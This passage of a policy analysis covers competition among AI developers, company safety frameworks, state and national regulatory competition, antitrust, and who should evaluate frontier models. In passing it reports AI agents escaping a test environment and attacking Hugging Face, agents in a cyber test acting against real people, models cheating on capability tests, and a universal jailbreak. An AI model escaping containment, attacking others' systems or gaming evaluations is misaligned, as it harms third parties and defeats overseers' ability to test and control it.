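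Experiments suggest that losing ground matters more than the models imply. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. In a similar game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company will lose all its earnings. The first experiment suggests that a regulator should watch trailing companies as closely as the leader, although people playing for small stakes are a weak guide to how corporate boards behave.

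### When safety research raises the risk

Better safety research can increase danger if companies use it to release more capable models sooner. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety encourages rivals to deploy less mature systems sooner. Suppose a new technique halves a model's danger at any given level of capability. If developers respond by releasing models that would previously have been three times as dangerous, the danger rises by 50%.

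This can happen, but it is not a general rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because waiting for that progress slows companies less. Rivalry can also reduce how much safety research gets done. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers use each generation of AI to study how to make AI safe. If rivals replace each generation twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to work with it. Competition also tends to move staff toward capabilities work.

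### Customers, lawsuits and a shared reputation

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. A bank may not buy a model that leaks its data, and a developer known for accidents may have trouble hiring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over, and that those companies then became much more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

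These pressures are strongest for faults that buyers can see. A customer can tell when a model writes bad code, but not how long its developer spent checking whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Liability is a weak deterrent for the largest harms, since a company can't pay more than it is worth.

Companies may also fear one another's accidents. If regulators and customers blame the whole industry for one company's failure, each company has a reason to care how the others behave. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI in July 2026, and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next model. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

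### How nuclear operators policed one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The owners of other US reactors concluded that a second accident anywhere could put them all out of business, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* tells the institute's history.

The institute sends teams of experienced nuclear staff, some on loan from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so a poor record embarrasses a company in front of its peers. Companies also face financial pressure. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, and since 1975 federal law has required reactor owners to contribute to a common fund if an accident at any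 reactor causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

Peer pressure had limits. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Safety performance improved across the industry in the 1980s, but federal regulation also became stricter, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the institute.

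AI developers lack much of what made this work. Utilities in the 1980s sold power in separate territories, usually as monopolies, so they did not lose customers by sharing lessons with other operators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same buyers. They have no common insurer, and no US agency has a standing power to shut down a developer for unsafe practices. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

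### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Several developers' frameworks make their safety commitments depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, whether the company adopted the measures depended partly on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month set its highest risk threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that added nothing to what rivals already offered could fall below it.

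In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier promise to hold back models unilaterally if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It also separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

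The reasoning is sound for one company, because a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first, but it is a poor rule for an industry. If every developer may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful company can lower everyone's standard. The clauses also weaken the state laws that require large developers to follow their own frameworks, because a developer that relaxes a safeguard under such a clause may still be complying with its framework. The clauses permit developers to relax safeguards, but they aren't evidence that any company has done so.

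### The call to slow down

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic asked for the common rule that such clauses leave out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what badly controlled agents might do once they were more capable. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
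2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and Elon Musk also backed the call, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh name Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another supporter and mention an open letter in which over 1,300 computer scientists asked Washington to back international work on tools for pacing AI. President Trump rejected the idea and called it a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

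The endorsements fit the models well. Companies quickly agreed to admit evaluators, which puts them at little disadvantage to their rivals, but limits on speed have to wait until every company accepts them. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that the leading startups could slow down at any time, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were also heading toward potentially record-breaking stock offerings. A company gives up little by publicly supporting a common limit, so its support is weak evidence that it would obey one. The endorsements do show that the chief executives of rival companies were willing to say that the race was going too fast.

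### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

An agreement among competitors to slow down resembles an agreement to restrict output, which antitrust law usually forbids. The law firm Holland & Knight warned that such an agreement would raise serious issues under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, and that existing legal protections would only partly cover it. Amodei wants a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss slowing down. Constantin points out that the European Union cannot grant such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

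American officials have been skeptical of an antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

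Distinguishing between kinds of cooperation resolves much of this disagreement. A federal policy statement from 2014 gives companies some assurance that they can share technical information about cyber threats, and the same approach could cover newly discovered ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The statement does not settle whether rivals may agree on release dates or the pace of development. Companies therefore face little legal risk in sharing safety information but a real risk in agreeing to slow down, which is the agreement that matters most in the race models.

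Antitrust law does not stop a company from testing longer on its own. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before addressing safety. A government can also set the limit by law. Developers that obey it have made no agreement with one another, and it also binds companies that would have stayed out of a voluntary deal.

### What experts expect from the race

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds. The experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They also estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would contribute to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments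 carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell from above 10% to about 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. So the experts seem to regard the race as dangerous but relatively easy to moderate. But the survey did not specify the precautions, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. Its definition of competition also includes rivalry between states. The figures are expert opinions and don't measure how much testing any company has skipped.

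### Which functions rivalry distorts most

Competition does the most harm to decisions to delay, restrict or withdraw a model, because rivals gain the sales that the developer loses. The competitor clauses in the frameworks support this, since they concern the safeguards required before release. This is the safety function that developers can least be trusted to perform alone.

Rivalry also discourages developers from reporting incidents. A developer that discloses a failure lets its rivals learn from it and gives its customers a reason to leave. If the developer stays quiet, outsiders may never find out. Nuclear operators shared such information freely partly because they weren't competing for customers.

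Audits are somewhat less exposed to competitive pressure, because a developer may want a good report to show buyers. But that also gives it a reason to hire a lenient auditor, and competition for clients can make auditors more lenient.

Rivalry harms evaluation less, since a developer needs much of the same testing to build a product that works. It mainly shortens the time for testing and affects how staff interpret borderline results. It does the most damage to tests for rare and catastrophic abilities, because those tests do little for sales.

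Competition harms emergency response and capacity building least. A company whose model is attacking someone's network usually wants to stop it as much as anyone does, though it may be too eager to restart the model afterward. Competition leads developers to hire skilled people and buy computing power, but it also encourages them to use both for new capabilities, and it raises salaries, which makes it harder for governments to hire the same people.

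The race models and the companies' frameworks strongly support the first place in this ranking, but the order of the middle three rests mostly on reasoning about who gains and who loses. The ranking also assumes that the government does not regulate developers. A penalty for skipping a required test, like the one in the two-developer game, could move evaluation down the list, and a rule that binds every developer could do the same for release decisions.

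## Estimating what rivalry between governments does to safety rules

A rule that binds every developer would remove much of the pressure to cut testing, but competition between governments may make them unwilling to write or enforce one. A strict state might lose companies to a lenient one, and a strict country might fall behind a competitor abroad. Economists and lawyers have argued for about seventy years over whether this kind of competition weakens rules, and have tested their theories mostly on pollution and banking.

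### Why competition might improve rules or weaken them

In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout gave the optimistic account, in which towns offer different mixtures of taxes and services and people move to the one that suits them. As Millimet (2013) explains in *Environmental Federalism*, this works only under demanding conditions: people must know what each place offers and be free to move there, their income must not depend on where they live, and one place's choices must not affect another. In practice people are less mobile, and only about 9% of Americans changed states in the five years before 2000.

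Companies can move as well. In 1988 Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab showed with a model that states competing for investment can still set the right pollution standard. The law professor Richard Revesz used the model in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997) to dispute the common view that states will undercut one another unless Congress sets a minimum.

Suppose a state can attract a factory by loosening a pollution limit. The factory would raise local wages by $8 million a year and do $10 million of harm to residents. A state that cares about its residents turns the factory down, even if its neighbors are eager to have it. But if the factory would also pay $3 million more in taxes than its public services cost, the state comes out $1 million ahead and accepts. The harm still exceeds the wages, and another state could have collected the tax. Subsidies have the opposite effect. If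 a factory would add $12 million in wages and do $10 million of harm, but the state has promised it a $3 million subsidy, the state is $1 million better off keeping its limit strict and losing the factory, even though the wages exceed the harm. Revesz concluded that there is no general reason to expect states' rules to be too weak rather than too strict.

He also doubted that a federal minimum would end a race, if there were one. If Congress set minimum pollution standards, states could compete by relaxing worker safety rules, and then by cutting taxes. Similarly, states that could no longer compete on AI safety rules could still offer tax breaks for data centers or shield developers from lawsuits.

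In a 1974 article, William Cary, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, described a race to the bottom in American company law. A company can incorporate in one state and do business in others, and it pays fees to the state it chooses. New Jersey attracted companies with a permissive law in the 1890s, and Delaware took the lead after New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, tightened that law. Cary argued that Delaware kept its lead by favoring managers over shareholders, and he called for national standards. Critics replied that investors would pay less for shares in a badly governed company, so managers had a reason to choose a state with good laws. That argument is weaker for AI safety, because most of the people a model might harm do not buy the developer's shares.

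Rules can also get stricter as they spread. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", named after the state's emission standards for cars. Carmakers had to meet the standards to sell in a large market, and other governments later adopted similar ones. The law professor Anu Bradford described a "Brussels effect", in which many companies follow the European Union's rules worldwide.

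| Account | Main conditions | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Tiebout | People move freely and know what each place offers; no spillovers | Services and rules suit residents |
| Oates and Schwab; Revesz | Many small jurisdictions; companies pay for exactly the public services they use; no spillovers | Efficient rules |
| Cary | Companies can change their governing law cheaply; the state earns fees from them | Weaker rules |
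| Vogel; Bradford | A large market with a capable and strict regulator; customers who stay put; one standard is cheaper than several | Stricter rules spread |

The two optimistic accounts assume there are no spillovers, but spillovers are very large for catastrophic AI risk. The accounts therefore cannot show that states will choose the right rules for frontier models, even if no state undercuts another. Revesz treats spillovers as a separate and valid reason for federal action. For example, a state could keep its own air clean by encouraging tall smokestacks near the border, which would harm its neighbors even without a race to the bottom.

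### What states did with pollution rules

Air pollution trends before Congress imposed national standards in 1970 are mixed evidence that states were racing to the bottom. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates 2001) reports that emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide kept growing, as we would expect in a race to the bottom. But soot and other particles had been declining since the late 1940s, and 82 local air pollution programs were running by 1956. In the 1980s the Reagan administration returned some environmental responsibilities to the states, and the studies that Millimet surveyed found no sign that emissions rose as a result.

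Matthew Potoski tested whether states go beyond the federal minimum. In a 1998 survey of state air pollution agencies, 11 of the 38 states that answered had a stricter air quality standard than the federal one for at least one of six major pollutants. Eight had stricter standards for new sources of pollution. Potoski concluded that there was no race to the bottom. But 27 of the 38 states kept to the federal air quality standards, which is also what a race to the bottom would produce. Another explanation, from Oates, is that the federal standards were already so strict that states had little reason to exceed them. We can't learn from the survey what states would have done without a federal floor.

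Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet asked in 2002 whether states copy their neighbors. Studies of this kind estimate an equation of roughly this form:

own strictness = ρ × (neighbors' average strictness) + other influences

States ignore one another when ρ is zero and move together when it is positive. A positive ρ doesn't reveal the cause, which may be competition for factories or voters comparing their own officials with those in neighboring states. Fredriksson and Millimet used data on the 48 contiguous states from 1977 to 1994 and measured strictness by what manufacturers spent on controlling pollution, with one measure adjusted for each state's mix of industries. They found that states moved together. When they separated strict states from lax ones, a state responded only if it was laxer than its neighbors, which fits a race to the top.

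In a companion study, they found that California had no unusual influence on other states. They measured the costs of running factories, whereas Vogel's main example was a standard for cars sold in California, so the finding does not refute him.

A state can also keep a strict law and stop enforcing it. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, David Konisky (2007) studied how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000. When neighboring states increased enforcement by 10%, a state increased its own by 5% to 15%. States also reduced enforcement when their competitors did, so the results supported a race to the top about as well as a race to the bottom. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, Konisky (2007) examined which states were most susceptible to downward pressure. He found modest evidence that states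 with small economies respond more, but little sign that slow growth, industries that can easily relocate or heavy pollution made a state more likely to follow its rivals.

Other studies have found downward pressure. In a 2006 study of surface mining in 23 states, Neal Woods found that states responded to their neighbors only when the neighbors enforced the law less. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom* (2021), he found that economic competition between states drove the spread of state laws that stop environmental agencies from going beyond federal requirements.

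Officials also say they feel this pressure. In 2005, Konisky surveyed 1,459 senior managers in state environmental agencies, and about a third replied. Of those, more than 60% said other states' actions influenced their own state's. Over a quarter said concern for industry had been fairly or very important in decisions to allow more pollution.

The evidence for a general race to the bottom is therefore weak, though there is stronger evidence of downward pressure on enforcement than on written standards. But spillovers can do great damage even without a race. Spencer Banzhaf and Andrew Chupp simulated pollution from US power plants under several kinds of policy. Compared with the best possible policy, a uniform national rule reduced social welfare by 0.2%, while letting each state serve only its own interest reduced it by 31.5%.

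### One bank, two examiners

Comparing enforcement across governments is difficult because an agency that seems strict may just oversee worse companies. American banking allows a fairer comparison because state and federal examiners share responsibility for state-chartered banks. Since the mid-1990s, they have taken turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on how a bank is doing, so neither examiner systematically arrives at a worse time. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

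The examiners apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. State examiners then partly offset this strictness, making 55% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the management rating, which leaves the most room for judgment. Under federal examiners, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans.

Later events suggest that state examiners were too lenient, rather than that federal examiners were too harsh. Banks with a one-standard-deviation larger gap between their past federal and state ratings were 40% more likely to get into severe trouble later. Federal examiners' strictness had no measurable effect on how fast banks' lending grew. States with large gaps also had more bank failures, though other differences between states may have affected failure rates.

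The study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. They were more lenient where unemployment was high, which suggests they were protecting the local economy. Shortages of money and skilled staff also contributed to leniency. A state AI office could face similar pressures, especially if a developer employs many people in the state and threatens layoffs.

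Having state and federal examiners take turns seems to have weakened supervision of state-chartered banks. Before the rotation began, both had supervised each bank at the same time. Agarwal and his coauthors compared state-chartered banks with similar banks under purely federal supervision and found that the state-chartered banks' ratings improved after the change, although they held slightly less capital. If a state and a national body both supervise AI developers, it is safer to let each act on its own findings than to have them alternate.

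A federal regulator can also be lenient. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the federal Office of Thrift Supervision after two other federal agencies began to scrutinize its business more closely. The risk of leniency is greatest when a company can choose its supervisor, even if all the options are federal.

### Duties a developer can escape

Whether an AI developer can escape a rule by moving depends on what triggers the rule. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to developers that do business in the state, so moving a headquarters to Texas does little to avoid them. A rule that applies only to training inside the state is much easier to avoid, because the developer can rent computing power elsewhere and offer the finished model to the same customers.

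Konisky cites three questions from Kathryn Harrison's work on regulatory competition: whether a company's threat to leave is credible, whether its departure would hurt, and how much political damage the government would suffer for giving in. A developer can credibly threaten to build its next data center in another state, but a threat to stop selling in California is much less believable.

A state's control over access to its market works better for some duties than others. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in the United States, 12% of it in California. It will not give up $1.2 billion to avoid a $20 million audit. Since a single audit can cover the whole company, people in every state benefit from it. But suppose California bans a feature that earns $500 million nationwide. Turning it off only for Californians would cost $60 million in lost profit and perhaps another $20 million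 to maintain a separate version. The developer would be $420 million better off doing that than removing the feature nationwide, so the ban would protect only Californians.

Testing before release, a published framework and an audit are like the first case, because a developer can't easily do them for one state alone. Warnings and restrictions that depend on a user's location are like the second. The size of a state's market also matters. If a state accounts for only 0.2% of the developer's national profits, or $20 million a year, even the audit might drive the developer out of that market.

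Some of the greatest risks arise before a developer releases a model. The model can escape during a test or while staff are using it internally. A state can try to cover these stages by requiring companies that sell there to monitor their unreleased models too. This requirement is harder to avoid than one based on a data center's location, though a court may have to decide how far the state's authority extends.

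### How the state AI laws spread

California's SB 1047 would have placed security duties and legal liability on developers doing business in the state. OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024. According to The Verge Today, the company argued that it would hurt the industry's growth and global leadership. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that leaving would not help a company that still did business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it focused on the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

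The veto seems to fit Cary's prediction better than any later step involving frontier models does. The state with the most to lose rejected a strict law after companies warned of economic damage. But Newsom's stated reasons also concerned the bill's design, so we can't tell how much the fear of losing companies mattered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less.

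SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, was weaker than SB 1047 but stronger than any other state's law on frontier models at the time. New York and Illinois then adopted its core requirements, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found a similar focus on published safety frameworks in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. This looks like Vogel's California effect, although the states chose to copy the law and were not forced to by companies' compliance elsewhere.

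New York is a less clear example of rules getting stricter. Its legislature passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's. Woods found a similar shift in mining enforcement, where states adjusted toward laxer neighbors. The governor may have feared losing companies, but she may also have valued uniform rules or given in to lobbying. New York still ended up with more regulation than it had before.

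Illinois fits the upward pattern best, because it added an annual audit to the shared template. The bill passed the state House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it, according to Capitol News Illinois. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. Companies and customers outside Illinois will pay for much of the audit, so the stricter law is not necessarily a better one.

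Colorado moved in the opposite direction. To prevent discrimination, its 2024 AI Act put duties on businesses that build or use AI systems for decisions about jobs, loans and housing. When Governor Jared Polis signed it, he warned that it could hurt the state's technology industry. Lawmakers postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it with a lighter version in 2026.

Many of the affected businesses were in Colorado, so the state bore more of the cost of its law than Illinois did. Their complaints also influenced local politicians more than a distant developer's would have. This fits the theory of downward pressure. But competition with other states is only part of the explanation, because businesses had also complained that the duties were hard to carry out, and the federal government was threatening to act against state AI laws.

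### OpenAI's change of position

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). By August, it was asking Governor Newsom to align California's rules with international standards, including those in the EU's AI Act, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025). OpenAI did not endorse California's SB 53 before the bill became law, and Anthropic was the only major developer that did, according to Terms.Law (2026).

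OpenAI later supported the law. In July 2026 Chris Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, set out a strategy of "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Under this strategy, states adopt matching laws until they amount to a national standard, while the federal government develops its own. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, including its audit, and had urged New York to align its law with California's.

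After its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organizations' systems (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

A company may prefer matching state laws because they save it money, even if it is no more concerned about safety than before. For example, the federal Clean Air Act lets states require cleaner gasoline, and by the early 2000s at least 15 different specifications were in use. In a study that Millimet surveyed, Ujjayant Chakravorty and colleagues estimated that a state's switch from unregulated gasoline to a clean fuel raised wholesale prices by 16%, and that switching from the same fuel as its neighbors to a blend that none of them used raised prices by at least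 14%. Audits and reporting forms are cheaper to vary than refinery production, but a developer that already complies with SB 53 still saves money if another state copies that law.

Carmakers made a similar calculation in 1965, when they supported the first federal law on vehicle pollution to avoid the strict emission rules that several states were adopting. A company's support for a common rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is strict. OpenAI's request for monitoring is somewhat stronger evidence of a change, because monitoring would add a duty that SB 53 lacks.

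Anthropic has encouraged states to exceed one another's safety rules. Terms.Law describes this approach as a ratchet and reports that Anthropic supported a Massachusetts proposal to make leading developers hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's and OpenAI's strategies are compatible as long as each new state adopts the existing template. They conflict when a state adds requirements, although OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit shows that it will accept some additions.

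Critics see the spread of California's rules as a problem in itself. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason that any comprehensive California AI law would probably become the national standard in practice. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compared state laws to laboratory experiments and said, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." He has a point about accountability, since people in Ohio cannot vote out California's legislators. But they would also be exposed to a dangerous model that California failed to regulate. They can have a say in either case only if a national body makes the decision.

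### The argument about China

Nations compete too, and opponents of AI regulation often argue that American rules would let China take the lead. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its 2025 request to override state laws. The argument is mainly about how strict the rules should be. A federal testing requirement would slow developers as much as an identical requirement in California, so the argument supports moving a safety function to the national level only to the extent that differences among state rules cause the delay.

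In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if three things are true: the lead lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and racing ahead makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three. On the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that gives up its safeguards gains only a brief advantage.

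On the second point, Abiri draws mainly on environmental regulation, where researchers have generally found that rules have small effects on competitiveness and prompt some new inventions. That evidence supports duties that are easy to meet, such as publishing a framework, but it is much less informative about a rule that would stop a training run for six months. On security, he answers that unregulated models would also help a country's enemies, for example by making biological weapons easier to build, and that racing would make very advanced AI harder to control.

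His argument about the lead is the most open to challenge. A gap of a few months might matter little for ordinary software but a great deal if AI is speeding up its successors' development. A small lead could then grow, although the same acceleration would make a loss of control more dangerous. As with rival companies, each country would also need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

The China argument applies much more strongly to some safety functions than to others. Reporting an incident within 72 hours barely affects the pace of research. Testing a finished model for three weeks delays its release, but the developer can keep working on the next one. A limit on training speed directly reduces a country's lead, so governments are likely to resist it until their rivals agree to the same limit. Many Chinese developers already face checks before release, though mainly for prohibited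 content.

Countries sometimes follow one another toward stricter rules. In a study of 139 countries and 110 environmental treaties between 1980 and 1999, Ronald Davies and Helen Naughton found that when a country's neighbors joined 10% more treaties, the country joined about 1.5% more. Countries responded mainly to the wealthy members of the OECD. Joining an environmental treaty usually requires a government to give up much less than slowing its AI industry would, so the study is better evidence that countries might adopt common testing standards than that they would agree to limit the pace of development.

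## Assigning model evaluation

National bodies have taken up testing more readily than any other safety function, but testing involves several steps, and no single body is best placed to do them all.

| Step | Best placed |
|---|---|
| Choosing which risks to test for | National body, within categories that a legislature sets |
| Designing the tests | National body for weapons and cyberattacks, developer for most other risks |
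| Running them | Developer, with a national team repeating the most important ones |
| Interpreting the results | National body, after hearing the developer's interpretation |
| Publishing them | Developer, under a legal duty; national body for its own findings |

### What each side brings

A body that answers to the people who could be hurt is well suited to choosing which risks to test for, since tests for rare catastrophes do little for a developer's sales. But a government can also choose too narrowly. Under the executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models need federal review based only on their cyber abilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but unusually good at virology could escape review.

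A national body can design tests using knowledge that no company can match. To learn whether a model gives real help with making a nerve agent, a tester has to know which steps usually stop people who try, and much of that knowledge is classified. National agencies also know which attacks foreign intelligence services can already carry out, so they can judge whether a model's hacking skill adds anything.

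The developer has the weights, the training data and early versions of the model. With the weights, testers can examine the model's internal activity, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which shows what someone who stole the weights could get out of it. They can check whether the training data included the test questions, and use early versions to see how fast an ability is growing and whether later training removed a fault or only hid it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misbehavior throughout training and using them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It would be hard for an outside body to do this work day by day.

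Outsiders can benefit from access to a model's weights without holding a copy. The developer can remove the safeguards from a version of the model and let a government team test it on the company's own computers. This is slower than working with a copy, but it doesn't create a second place from which someone could steal the model.

Interpreting test results leaves the most room for a conflict of interest. Suppose novices using a model complete 30% of the steps in a mock weapons exercise, while novices without it complete 22%. A developer's staff could reasonably call this a small difference, since both groups failed. A weapons specialist might see that the extra steps were the hardest ones. Someone also has to check how a model reached its answers before trusting its score, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has caught models trying to cheat on its capability tests.

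### Testing by agreement in the United States

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware reported that every major US frontier developer now takes part in voluntary testing before release.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models never released to the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI can test in classified settings, bring in specialists from other agencies and keep studying a model after its release. Its access can be very good, but only because the companies agree to give it. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that a House discussion draft of June 2026 would have written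 CAISI's role into law without giving it a veto over releases.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a separate review. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps choose.

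The order therefore provides for a review of at most thirty days, and a three-day review would also comply. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the government keeps its access after a thirty-day review and partners use the model for another month, testers have twice as long before the general release. They gain almost no time if partners get the model only a day before everyone else.

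Competition shaped these terms. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but withdrew it over fears for American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the draft allowed up to 90 days of government access and that some in the industry wanted 14. A review that applied equally to every American developer would not change their ranking against one another, so the stated worry was about foreign rivals.

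Officials finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The largest companies had read it, while open-source developers were largely left out, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The details of a classified test have to stay secret because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on who must be tested, for how long and by whom. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

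On paper, a developer loses nothing by declining the review, because the order rules out any mandatory license or clearance, but it is less clear whether this holds in practice. In July 2026, thezvi's *AI #176 Part 2* quoted a news report that the White House was using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models. A company that expects such treatment may not feel free to refuse. A published legal duty to submit to testing would demand more of developers than the order does, but they would know what it required and the consequences of refusing.

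### Testing in Britain and the European Union

AISI also depends on voluntary access. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems in the two years before December 2025 (AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report*), and it works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It tests models before release and gives developers its findings, but it cannot approve or ban a model (Eastern Eye, *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*). It paused its riskiest cyber tests in 2026 after agents in one of them acted against real people, and had resumed most of its testing by October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

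A foreign government's access can also depend on the developer's home government. Conner left open whether the American framework stops companies from sharing unreleased models with other countries. That same month, thezvi noted in *AI #190* that AISI had regained access, which implies that it had lost access for a time.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows that voluntary testing can improve a model's safeguards but does not ensure that the final version is properly tested. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting around the model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it fixed the problem and that outside testers it had hired confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI had no obligation to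 wait until it could. As a result, AISI could not tell the public whether the released version was safe.

The EU's AI Office is the only one of these bodies with a legal right to test. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

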